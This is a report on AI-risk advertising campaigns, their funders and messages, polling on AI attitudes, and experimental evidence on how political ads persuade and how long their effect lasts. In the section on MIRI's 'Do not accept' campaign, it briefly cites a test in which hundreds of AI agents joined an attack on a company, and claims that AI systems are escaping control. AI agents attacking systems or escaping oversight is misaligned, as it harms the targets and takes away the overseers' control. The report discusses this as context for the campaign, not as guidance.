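# Paid advertising and public persuasion campaigns about AI risk

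## What is AI-risk advertising meant to change?

AI-risk advertising warns of harm from artificial intelligence or calls on governments to regulate, slow or prohibit it. The harms range from lost jobs and scams to the possibility that people lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Since 2023, and on a larger scale in 2026, groups worried about advanced AI have bought such ads on television, in online video, in cinemas and on billboards. They ultimately want to change law or policy. The ads can directly change only what some people know, think or do, and the groups hope legislators will respond to that.

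Most AI-risk advertising is issue advertising, meaning paid messages about a policy question that do not ask people to vote for or against a candidate. Buyers of election ads learn on a known date whether their side won, but issue advertisers have no such date and may wait years for a bill. Some ads are hard to classify. An ad that criticises a senator's record on AI a month before polling day may be worded as an issue ad but intended to influence the election.

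Paid media is space, airtime or sponsorship that a group buys. Earned media is news coverage and sharing that the group gets without paying. A group chooses the words, audience and timing of its paid media, but journalists and members of the public make those choices for earned media. A paid billboard can also lead to earned media if a newspaper prints a photograph of it, and it is then hard to tell how much of any change in opinion came from the billboard purchase itself.

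### From money to policy

Several steps separate paying for an ad from a vote in a legislature, and a campaign that works through public opinion depends on all of them.

The group first has to find someone willing to sell it ad space that reaches the right audience, at a price it can pay. A broadcaster or platform may refuse the ad, or prices may jump before an election. The next step is exposure, which means the ad plays or appears where the intended people are. Televisions are sometimes on in empty rooms, and a badly planned campaign can reach the same heavy viewers thirty times and miss everyone else. Exposure doesn't guarantee attention, because people skip, scroll, talk over the ad or look at another screen. Someone who could not say afterwards what the ad was about is unlikely to have changed their mind because of it.

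A viewer who pays attention may then change a belief, for instance about how likely AI is to cause serious harm. To do so, the viewer has to understand the claim and find it credible. An ad can fail at this step because the viewer distrusts the sponsor, takes the warning for science fiction, or, less obviously, already agrees with it.

An ad can convince someone that AI is dangerous without winning their support for the policy its sponsor wants. That person may instead conclude that their own country should build AI first, that government would only make things worse, or that nothing can stop it. Even if the ad does win their support, it may fade before a legislature acts, because legislatures are slow and persuasive effects shrink after exposure ends, a process known as decay.

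Salience, the next consideration after persistence, is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. A voter who favours AI regulation but chooses candidates on taxes and health care gives a legislator little reason to act. Legislators also have to notice that voters' priorities have changed. They judge what voters think from polls, letters, phone calls, public meetings and what happens to colleagues, and they may be wrong. They may also see correctly that voters agree with a policy but will not punish anyone for ignoring it. For now, neither American party has a clear lead on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the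 Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. This could be an opening for whichever party moves first, or a sign that voters do not yet connect AI with their choice of party.

The last step is the vote. A legislator who wants to act still needs a bill, a committee that will pass it, leaders who will schedule it and enough colleagues to vote for it, while opponents lobby against it.

A campaign loses people at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign reaches 5 million adults and half of them pay attention. One in ten of those changes a belief about AI, half of that group also change their view of the law, and half of those still hold the new view when a bill comes up. That leaves 62,500 people, or 1.25% of the audience. Spread evenly over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, they come to about 144 in each. Doubling either attention or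 persistence would double the result, so a campaign can lose most of its effect at a step its buyers never measured. Some campaigns try to skip the middle steps by aiming their ads at legislators and their staff.

### Four different aims

Groups that buy ads about AI risk often speak of "raising awareness", which can mean at least four things. Awareness in the strict sense is knowing that an issue, a claim or an organisation exists. Agreement is taking the advertiser's side. Priority (salience as a goal) is caring about the issue more than about others. Action is taking a step such as writing to a representative, donating, joining a group or changing a vote.

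A campaign can achieve one of these aims without achieving another. People can hear of a claim and reject it. They can also agree without much awareness, since a respondent who has never thought about AI policy can still support safety rules when an interviewer describes them. An ad that makes AI seem more important may raise its priority on both sides, motivating investors in AI companies as much as worried parents. Action requires far fewer people than a majority, because a few hundred persistent callers can keep a congressional office busy whatever the rest of the district thinks.

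Polls most often blur the distinction between agreement and priority. A Fox News poll of registered voters in May 2026 found that 40% considered it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% considered it very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But respondents can call any number of issues urgent, so a question that limits their choices is a better test of priority. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21% of respondents included AI when asked to pick the top five issues for the president and Congress.

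### How researchers measure an effect

Polls taken before and after an ad campaign cannot separate its effect from that of other events in the same period. Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, six points more than in December 2025. Groups ran AI-risk ads during those months, but there was also a lot of alarming news, including warnings about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) going rogue.

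Researchers therefore use randomized tests. They choose at random who sees a message, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in opinion between the groups, usually expressed in percentage points.

In a survey experiment, recruited participants watch a message and answer questions, usually at once. Suppose 1,000 people watch an AI-risk ad and 1,000 others watch something unrelated. If 64% of the first group and 60% of the second then support a law, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. Chance alone could produce that gap, because with groups this small the margin of error on the difference is a little over 4 points either way. With 10,000 people in each group, it falls to about 1.3 points. These tests are cheap enough for political consultants to run in bulk. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*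 pools in-survey experiments on more than 1,000 social and influencer-style videos, made between January 2025 and March 2026, and plots how much each one raised support for Democrats. Populist messages about AI did better than messages on other topics, but the outcome measured was support for a party, not for an AI law.

A survey experiment leaves out several steps between running an ad and changing public opinion. Participants have agreed to watch, so exposure is certain, attention is probably higher than at home, and nobody has had time to forget. A field experiment includes those steps because researchers deliver a real campaign to randomly chosen people or places and measure opinion separately. Suppose a group picks 20 of 40 cities at random, runs the same ad there, and surveys all 40 two weeks later without mentioning the ad. Support is 61% in the cities with ads and 60% in the others,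 an effect of 1 point. If only a quarter of the people in the first 20 cities saw the ad, and it changed nobody else's opinion, then the effect on those who saw it was 1 divided by 0.25, or 4 points. This would match a survey experiment that found a 4-point effect, although comparing 4 points with 1 could make the ad seem to have failed in the real world. Field experiments cost much more, and even with 40 cities, local shifts in opinion can make a small effect hard to detect.

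Advertisers use two measures to describe what they buy, and neither measures persuasion. CPM is the price of one thousand impressions, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one person. At a CPM of $20, a budget of $100,000 buys 5 million impressions, enough to show the ad ten times each to 500,000 people. Gross rating points, or GRPs, measure how much television advertising a group bought. They are the percentage of the audience reached times the average number of exposures. A campaign that reaches 60% of a city's adults five times each has 300 GRPs. A campaign that reaches 30% of them ten times each also has 300 GRPs, although 70% of the city's adults never see it. In a city of one million adults, 300 GRPs amount to 3 million impressions, which would cost $60,000 at the same CPM.

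### What Americans already think

Polls on AI vary a good deal in quality and wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys that all drew their respondents at random, and left out the many online polls that anyone can join. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive, though many people chose a middle answer where pollsters offered one. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In Pew's first survey on the question, in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one, and by 2026 the ratio was above five to one. The shift was not steady, and Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI in its own surveys cooled this year after improving for two years.

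People also worry about the extreme risks that many AI-risk ads are about. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

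Support for regulation is higher still. Quinnipiac found that 91% considered it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, with 9% against. The second figure deserves more weight because the question included a trade-off. Labow reported that 64% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, and that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

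Much of this agreement is older than the large campaigns of 2026. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 72% of Americans, and 66% of Donald Trump's supporters, wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Some measures of agreement hardly moved during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, though the answer options differed. In Navigator Research's polls, the share of people putting AI among their top five issues tripled over the same year, from 7% in December 2025. Whatever caused this rise, that share had much more room to grow than agreement, which was already high.

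### Where ads have room to work

An ad has more room to raise the priority people give AI than to raise support for safety standards. Because 86% of people already support independent safety standards, an ad that won over one in twenty of the rest would raise support by only 0.7 of a point. A survey experiment would need more than 18,000 people in each group to shrink its margin of error to that size. If 79% of people leave AI out of their top five priorities, and the same ad persuaded one in twenty of them to include it, the gain would be almost 4 points.

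The assumption of an equal success rate is optimistic in both cases. Most of the 14% oppose the standards outright, and are presumably harder to persuade than the people who changed their minds earlier. To put AI on a list of five, people must take something else off it, and an ad about AI doesn't make rent or medical bills seem less pressing. So the figures show how many people could still change their answers, but not much about how easily an ad could change them. Advertising may also be worth buying just to keep agreement at its current level, if AI companies are paying for opposing ads.

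How many people an AI-risk campaign still has to persuade depends on what it wants them to support. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. The public is more willing to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all of humanity at most intellectual tasks. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported a poll in which 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop it until it is provably safe and controllable. That result calls for some caution because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the poll alongside its own open letter calling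 for such a ban. But Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies that build it. A group that wants a general halt may therefore still need to win a majority, though few people remain to be convinced of the case for safety standards.

The room for persuasion also differs between the parties. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A campaign that needs votes from both parties in Congress has more conservatives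 to persuade than the national averages suggest.

AI-risk advertising has the most room to change whether people act, which polls hardly measure. The United States has roughly 265 million adults. If two-thirds of them want more regulation, and one in a thousand of that group wrote to their representative, each House office would receive about 400 letters. An ad could prompt those letters without changing any opinions, and a survey experiment that measured only opinions would then record no effect.

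## What have AI safety groups bought since 2023?

Some of the best-known AI safety groups were late to start advertising. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, then began warning about the race to superintelligence, as MIRI (2025) explained to donors. Its communications strategy for 2024 listed the channels it had tried so far, all earned media: op-eds, podcasts, and interviews with newspapers, magazines and radio. MIRI hoped to move into books, videos and possibly film. It found the effect of each channel hard to measure, so it kept using them all.

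The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, also reached a wide public without buying advertising. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it. About two years later it hired John Sherman, a journalist with a podcast on AI risk, to lead its public engagement. The Center's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* describes plans for emotional video ads, work with influencers and print placements, but gives no budget or dates. Groups often announce plans like these but say little about what they later buy. Small purchases leave even less of a public record, so any list of AI-risk campaigns is incomplete.

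On June 30, 2025, a new group called the Alliance for Secure AI began a six-figure ad campaign in the Washington area, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). The group made one ad for conservatives and another for liberals. The conservative ad ran on Fox News and Newsmax and showed Senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity, which Musk put at 20 percent. It also showed Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, warning that tech workers would lose their jobs. The liberal ad ran on MSNBC and CNN and showed the podcaster Ezra Klein and Senator Bernie Sanders talking about work.

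A six-figure sum buys little television time, but the Alliance ran the ads where members of Congress and their staff live, while Congress was arguing over AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. It aimed the ad about annihilation at conservatives and the one about jobs at liberals. In YouGov's surveys, conservatives' worry about AI ending humanity has barely changed since 2023.

### "Protect What's Human"

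On February 9, 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2025 open letter against superintelligence, launched an ad campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI said it could spend up to $8 million, starting with a six- to seven-figure sum in each state (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Several of these states were considering AI laws, and all five had a Senate election that November. FLI complained that ordinary people's views on AI were missing from the election debate.

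News reports soon called it an $8 million campaign, although that figure was a maximum. The figure for North Carolina is firmer: FLI was spending $1.2 million there on television, streaming and online ads, according to Cardinal & Pine, a local news outlet. At an illustrative price of $20 per thousand impressions, that would buy 60 million impressions, or an average of about seven per adult in the state.

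The campaign's two 60-second ads, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, parents talking to their children, and children reading, riding bikes and playing guitar. The narrator of "Hands" says that American hands built the country, that tools made people faster and stronger without ever replacing them, and that a machine can't take pride in a day's work or teach a son right from wrong. "Wisdom" is about growing up. According to Combs's *Protect what's human*, its narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The campaign's closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

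Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.ai and Google after her 14-year-old son took his own life, endorsed FLI's campaign and spoke about AI entering children's lives without their parents noticing.

The closing text and the narration that reporters quoted mention neither extinction nor a particular law. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Cardinal & Pine that he wanted outside testing of AI systems before release, much as governments require for drugs, and that the public had to demand that governments act. *Protect what's human*, on FLI's website, makes milder requests, inviting visitors to sign up for action alerts, watch a video and tell family and friends.

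FLI said at the launch that large majorities in all five states already supported regulating AI. A later poll finding majority support in Iowa or Maine would therefore not be evidence that the ads had any effect. FLI mentioned no comparison states in its launch statement.

### Public First Action and Anthropic's $40 million

Public First Action has far more money. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started it in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a political group that is funded by AI executives and investors and generally opposes strict AI rules. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt advocacy group that federal law allows to run issue ads (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). It also has ties to three political action committees that back candidates, one for Republicans, one for Democrats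 and one bipartisan. Ads for candidates are a separate category, and there are many of them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns of that kind.

The group's first ad ran in Tennessee on February 12, 2026. It promoted two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill for a national AI framework, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* described the group's planned television campaign as "thanking" the senator for work on tech policy. Blackburn was running for governor at the time, so a Tennessee voter could easily have mistaken the issue ad for an election ad.

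Later that month Public First Action, which had by then raised nearly $50 million, began running ads in New Jersey that called for AI regulation (Kang, *Anthropic-backed super PAC Public First Action begins running ads urging AI regulations*). In July it started a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The Republican Party had more voters left to persuade than the Democratic Party. More than $7 million of the project's money went into launch ads, which featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. That was nearly as much as FLI was prepared to spend on its whole campaign.

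Much of the group's money comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, which gave it $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted more transparency from AI developers, export controls on advanced chips, rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a federal framework that would not override state laws unless it was stronger. It gave another $20 million in July, when Anthropic (2026) argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments needed a way to slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. It described the gift as one way to raise the salience of the policy debate, and few sponsors say so plainly that they want to make an issue a higher priority more than they want to win agreement.

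Both donations came on the condition that Public First Action not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. This rules out paying for an ad that asks people to vote for someone. It probably still allows an ad that praises a senator's bill while the senator is running for governor, like the one in Tennessee, whichever donor paid for it. And if Anthropic's $40 million covers the issue ads, Public First Action can spend more of the money from donors who set no such condition on election work.

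How much the restriction matters depends on how much other money the group has. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The second gift would have taken the total past $100 million, with Anthropic's share at 40% or a little less. Campaign finance watchdogs have not treated the restriction as decisive. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic with OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among AI donors who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterms. The Center called this an open effort to elect candidates who would advance the donors' preferred policies. Anthropic responds that its money cannot be used to elect anyone, and that the rules it supports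 would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which ran a much narrower campaign in Massachusetts. Representative Lori Trahan was working on a bill that would have overridden many state AI laws. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* reports that ARI bought ads in Trahan's district asking constituents to call her in opposition to the bill and to sign a petition. This was the most concrete request made by any of these campaigns. The ads dealt with children and civil rights.

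### "Do not accept"

In November 2026, MIRI and the creative agency Don't Panic launched "Do not accept", a short film with a website. MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and put up outdoor ads in New York. The idea comes from the terms and conditions that people agree to online without reading. MIRI's chief executive said that the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence, and that the campaign would let people see what AI companies were signing them up for.

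Neither MIRI's website nor the early discussion of the film gives the film's budget. MIRI is small compared with Public First Action. Its fundraiser at the end of 2025, the first in six years, raised just over $1.8 million plus matching funds, against a target of $6 million.

The website, *Do not accept*, has five terms written in the voice of the AI companies. The visitor "accepts" that AI systems are already escaping control, that their makers do not understand how they work, that the companies keep breaking their safety commitments, that this will very likely kill everyone, and that the companies can't stop because someone else might build it first. MIRI supports the terms with news stories and quotations. For the first, it cites an August 2026 Reuters report about an OpenAI test in which around 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the broken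 commitments, it gives a list of companies that includes Anthropic, which dropped a promise to pause development. Anthropic is also the largest known donor to another AI-risk campaign. Visitors can press a button to refuse the terms and add their name, email address and town.

People who share MIRI's worry soon criticized the campaign. In *rcc's Shortform*, a November 10 post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc argued that MIRI had not defined superintelligence, so viewers might not know what it was, or might confuse it with Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. rcc also objected that the film gave no reason to believe its claim that superintelligence threatened everything people love.

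rcc had no objection to emotional ads and set out how they normally work. The viewer learns that something is happening, feels bad about it, concludes that it is bad, and does what the ad suggests to stop it. In MIRI's film the bad feeling attaches to human extinction, while the request is to stop superintelligence, and nothing connects the two. All the emotion can then do is persuade people that extinction would be bad, which they thought already. Viewers have to visit the website to hear the argument, and rcc asked who would bother. Would anyone look up a site because an ad told them that scientists were trying to kill them?

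Caleb Biddulph replied that this comparison was unfair because plenty of people distrust AI companies, and films such as *The Terminator* have made everyone familiar with the idea of AI killing off humans. Biddulph thought the AI safety movement already had many intellectual arguments for people who like them, and that many others respond better to an emotional appeal followed by an explanation. A third commenter, Seth Herd, argued that any advertising was better than none, because in a culture where people advertise what they care about, a lack of ads suggests that hardly anyone cares. rcc disagreed with Biddulph about *The Terminator*, arguing that most people know AI from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about its mistakes, and don't connect those with killer machines.

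The Quinnipiac poll supports Biddulph's view. Nearly three-quarters of adults told interviewers they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, so most viewers seem able to supply the missing connection when asked. But agreeing with an interviewer is easier than making the connection unprompted in a cinema. The film may remind viewers who are already worried and make AI seem more pressing to them. The remaining quarter, who aren't worried, get very little from it, and rcc's complaint is mostly about them.

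The website partly answers the criticism, though its headline terms still refer to "our AIs" and don't define superintelligence. It gives reasons to think that companies may lose control of their systems. On why that would lead to everyone's death, visitors first see the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its famous signatories, which shows who is worried but doesn't explain how the deaths would come about.

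### Small ads on Reddit

The Reddit ads bought by AIGSI and AISGF, two allied groups whose staff take no salary, are among the cheaper purchases. The ads are long text posts about the danger that AI might kill everyone. The groups also run a chatbot that argues the case with anyone willing to talk to it, and they use it to learn which arguments persuade which people.

AIGSI and AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone* reports more performance figures than any of the larger campaigns do. About 5% of the people shown an ad clicked on it, and up to 11% did for the best ads. The groups put the normal rate on Reddit at 0.2–0.6%. Between 5% and 6% shared the ads. Three-quarters of the votes on the ads were upvotes, while most ads on Reddit get more downvotes than upvotes. Clicks cost as little as 10 cents and always less than 50. Chatbot users gave an average answer of nearly 5 on a scale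 from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "Completely changed my mind". The groups conclude that they are convincing people and should expand.

### What the ads warn of, and what they want

| Campaign | Main harms | Request | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Secure AI, June 2025 | Extinction and jobs for conservatives, jobs for liberals | Not reported | Six figures |
| "Protect What's Human", February 2026 | Lost childhood, work and relationships | Support regulation, sign up for alerts, tell others | Up to $8 million |
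| Public First Action, from February 2026 | Children's safety; its founders also stress jobs and China | Support AI safeguards and the lawmakers behind them | Over $7 million for the July launch |
| ARI in Massachusetts | Children, civil rights | Call one representative, sign a petition | Not reported |
| AIGSI and AISGF on Reddit | Extinction | Read the post, talk to a chatbot | Under 50 cents a click |
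| "Do not accept", November 2026 | Extinction, broken promises by companies | Add a name | Not reported |

The sponsors with the most money talk least about extinction, perhaps with good reason. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). FLI's two ads are about work and relationships. But the ranking doesn't measure how well ads work, and an ad about a low-ranked worry could have more effect because viewers have heard less about it.

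Campaigning on familiar harms also carries a risk for a group whose real concern is superintelligence. Suppose a father in Michigan sees "Wisdom" and decides that chatbots are bad for his daughter. He may well back a law on chatbots for children, which FLI would welcome, but that law would do nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence. Viewers who accept MIRI's message have no easier remedy to settle for, but there are probably fewer of them, and the policy MIRI wants them to support is far harder to pass.

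Most of the campaigns share a distrust of the companies. FLI opposed "Big Tech" and its political committees in the launch statement, ARI's petition is at a site called NoBigTechImmunity, and MIRI wrote its whole website in the companies' voice. The campaign group Ekō goes further in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition for a declaration that FLI helped to organise, which casts billionaires as villains who treat the world as a laboratory. The theme suits a coalition because people can dislike AI companies for different reasons, but this also makes it hard for a legislator to infer which law the angry voters want.

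### Why clicks and signatures don't show persuasion

These sponsors' public accounts contain no controlled evaluations, though some sponsors may have private results. They mostly publish counts of people who did something after seeing an ad or visiting a website.

The Reddit figures are the most detailed, so they show the difficulty best. If 5% of people click and each click costs between 10 and 50 cents, a thousand impressions cost between $5 and $25. That price is fairly ordinary, but the share who clicked stands out. The click rate doesn't show what the other 95% thought, or what the clickers thought beforehand. People click because they are curious, want to argue, or were already worried and like to read about it. Advertising systems can make this worse by showing an ad mostly to people likely to click.

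Click rates are weak evidence of whether an ad persuades people. For example, suppose two ads are each shown to 100,000 people. The first gets 5,000 clicks, all from people who already wanted AI regulated, and changes nobody's mind. The second gets 500 clicks, but also makes 1,000 people who never clicked slightly more in favour of regulation. Anyone comparing click rates would spend the whole budget on the first ad. Views are even weaker evidence, since a click at least takes some attention.

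The chatbot scores are at least about people's opinions, but they come only from users who clicked, stayed to talk and then chose to answer. The groups themselves treat replies from untargeted ads as more representative than the rest. The chatbot also asked "How helpful was this?" on a scale that ended at "Completely changed my mind", so users who found the conversation useful but had agreed from the start had no sensible answer. One person who chose 0 explained that they had already been convinced. It would have been better to ask users how worried they were before and after the conversation, and better still to also give a random half of them a conversation on another subject.

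Petitions have a different weakness, because most people who sign one already agreed with it. Signatures can also be wrongly credited to ads. When ARI announced its Massachusetts ads, it said its petition had over 4,000 signatures, but ARI and its partners had launched the petition in May, before those ads ran, so the new ads could not have produced those signatures. Ekō promises that its signatures will give lawmakers "a political mandate" to act, but a lawmaker might reasonably want to know how many signers live in the district and would change their vote over AI.

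Sponsors sometimes claim an effect on legislators. More than 125 British lawmakers support ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence and also pays video creators to cover the subject. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* partly attributes this support to the thousands of messages those lawmakers received from the public. The messages may have helped, but ControlAI has also briefed more than 400 lawmakers across four countries since November 2024, and a lawmaker who received both may not know which mattered.

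If a campaign aims to get people to act, signatures and phone calls are some evidence that it worked. The Center for AI Safety asks for a postcode on Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge that video creators promote, so that it can send each signature to the signer's representative. But a sponsor also has to know how many people would have signed without the ads. MIRI asks its signers for a city or town, so it could have tested this fairly easily by putting up its outdoor ads in a few randomly chosen cities and comparing signatures per thousand residents there with the rate elsewhere. With outdoor ads only in New York, a high count there could just mean that New Yorkers follow AI news more closely.

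## Does political advertising change minds, and for how long?

AI-risk groups have published no controlled tests of their ads. Election campaigns and the researchers who work with them have run more than two hundred such tests, nearly all of ads about candidates. These tests measure two things that are easy to confuse: how much an ad changes opinion soon after people see it, and how much of that change remains when they vote.

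### Opinion straight after an ad

During the 2016 presidential race, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated the same survey experiment in 29 weeks between March and Election Day. Each time, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two current campaign ads and others watched an ad for car insurance. All then rated the candidates and said how they planned to vote. In total, 34,000 people took part in 59 experiments on 49 ads.

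On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the advertiser wanted. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero even with that many participants.

Coppock and colleagues looked for large effects hidden by the small average and found hardly any, though campaign consultants and many academics suppose that such effects exist for the right audience. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups worked about as well as ads from candidates. Democrats, Republicans and independents all responded by similar amounts. A few of the 59 experiments gave striking results, but this is expected by chance with samples of 1,000 people. If only those few had been published, readers might have based a theory on each.

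A much larger archive comes from Swayable, a company that tests campaign ads before they air. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 of its survey experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, covering 617 ads by 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. They had the complete archive, so no campaign could withhold results for ads that failed. The campaigns were all Democratic or left-leaning, and the analysis includes ads for and against candidates but excludes ads about issues.

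The average ad moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races below presidential level, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, almost the same as in the 2016 presidential race. With so many respondents, Hewitt and colleagues could also detect real differences between ads. The standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the average effect. In the 2020 lower-level races, an ad one standard deviation above average moved voting intentions by 1.7 points, and an ad one below moved them by 0.7.

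No one could predict which ads would work best. Research assistants coded the ads for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features that consultants and academics think important, but the features associated with stronger effects in 2018 mostly were not in 2020. Campaigns can get better results by making several ads and testing them. If a campaign makes five ads whose effects vary as much as those in 2020, and runs a test large enough to find the best one, that ad will move opinion by about 1.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 without testing. That is about 50% more people persuaded for the same airtime. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, it was worthwhile for campaigns to spend more than a tenth of their media budget on such tests.

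### The Texas experiment

A survey taken minutes after an ad can't show how long the ad's effect lasts. The best-known evidence on duration comes from Texas, where Governor Rick Perry, running for re-election in 2006, let four political scientists decide when and how heavily his ads would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) call it the first large-scale experiment on paid political advertising in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* The experiment used about $2 million of television and radio time. The journalist Sasha Issenberg explained how unusual this was in an interview on the public radio station KUNC (2011). Campaigns normally buy ads where their polls suggest they need them, so places with many ads already differ from places with few.

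J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, describes how the experiment worked in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. The researchers took 18 of the state's 20 media markets, the areas that share the same local stations, and grouped them by their social and economic make-up. They randomly chose the week in January when each market's television ads would start, and then how much airtime it would get. They also randomized the timing of the radio ads. Every day, interviewers phoned a fresh random sample of voters in each market and asked about the candidates without mentioning the ads. Because the markets started in different weeks, the researchers could compare those already on air with those still waiting, and statewide news could not explain a difference between them.

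Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in the weeks when the television ads ran, and about 6 points higher at the heaviest volume. A week later, the effect of the earlier ads was −0.17 points, which is essentially zero. When interviewers called the same voters again five weeks later, just before the March primary, the gain was gone. The radio ads had no significant effect at any point.

Results from one governor's campaign in 18 markets are a narrow basis for a general rule, and the ad may have been easy to forget. It showed sweeping landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about being proud of Texas, which left viewers with a pleasant feeling but little argument. The Future of Life Institute's "Hands", which shows farmers and carpenters, is closer to this style than MIRI's list of charges against AI companies is.

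### How fast effects fade

The Texas study compared whole weeks, so it could not show how the effect declined from one day to the next. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated this daily decline from surveys that interviewed different people on every day of a campaign. For the 2000 presidential election, they used about 12,000 respondents and matched each one with the ads that had run in their media market on each of the previous 42 days. For the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, they used 3,002 respondents in five states. The ads were not randomly assigned, so the estimates depend on statistical controls. It is reassuring that respondents who never watched television news, and so probably saw few ads, showed no effect from the ads in their area.

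Researchers often summarise fading as a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink to half its size. If t is the number of days since exposure, then

effect(t) = initial effect × 2^(−t / half-life)

If an ad campaign raises support for a law by 4 percentage points and the effect has a half-life of four days, 2 points remain after four days, 1 point after eight days and half a point after twelve. After four weeks, or seven half-lives, about 0.03 of a point remains.

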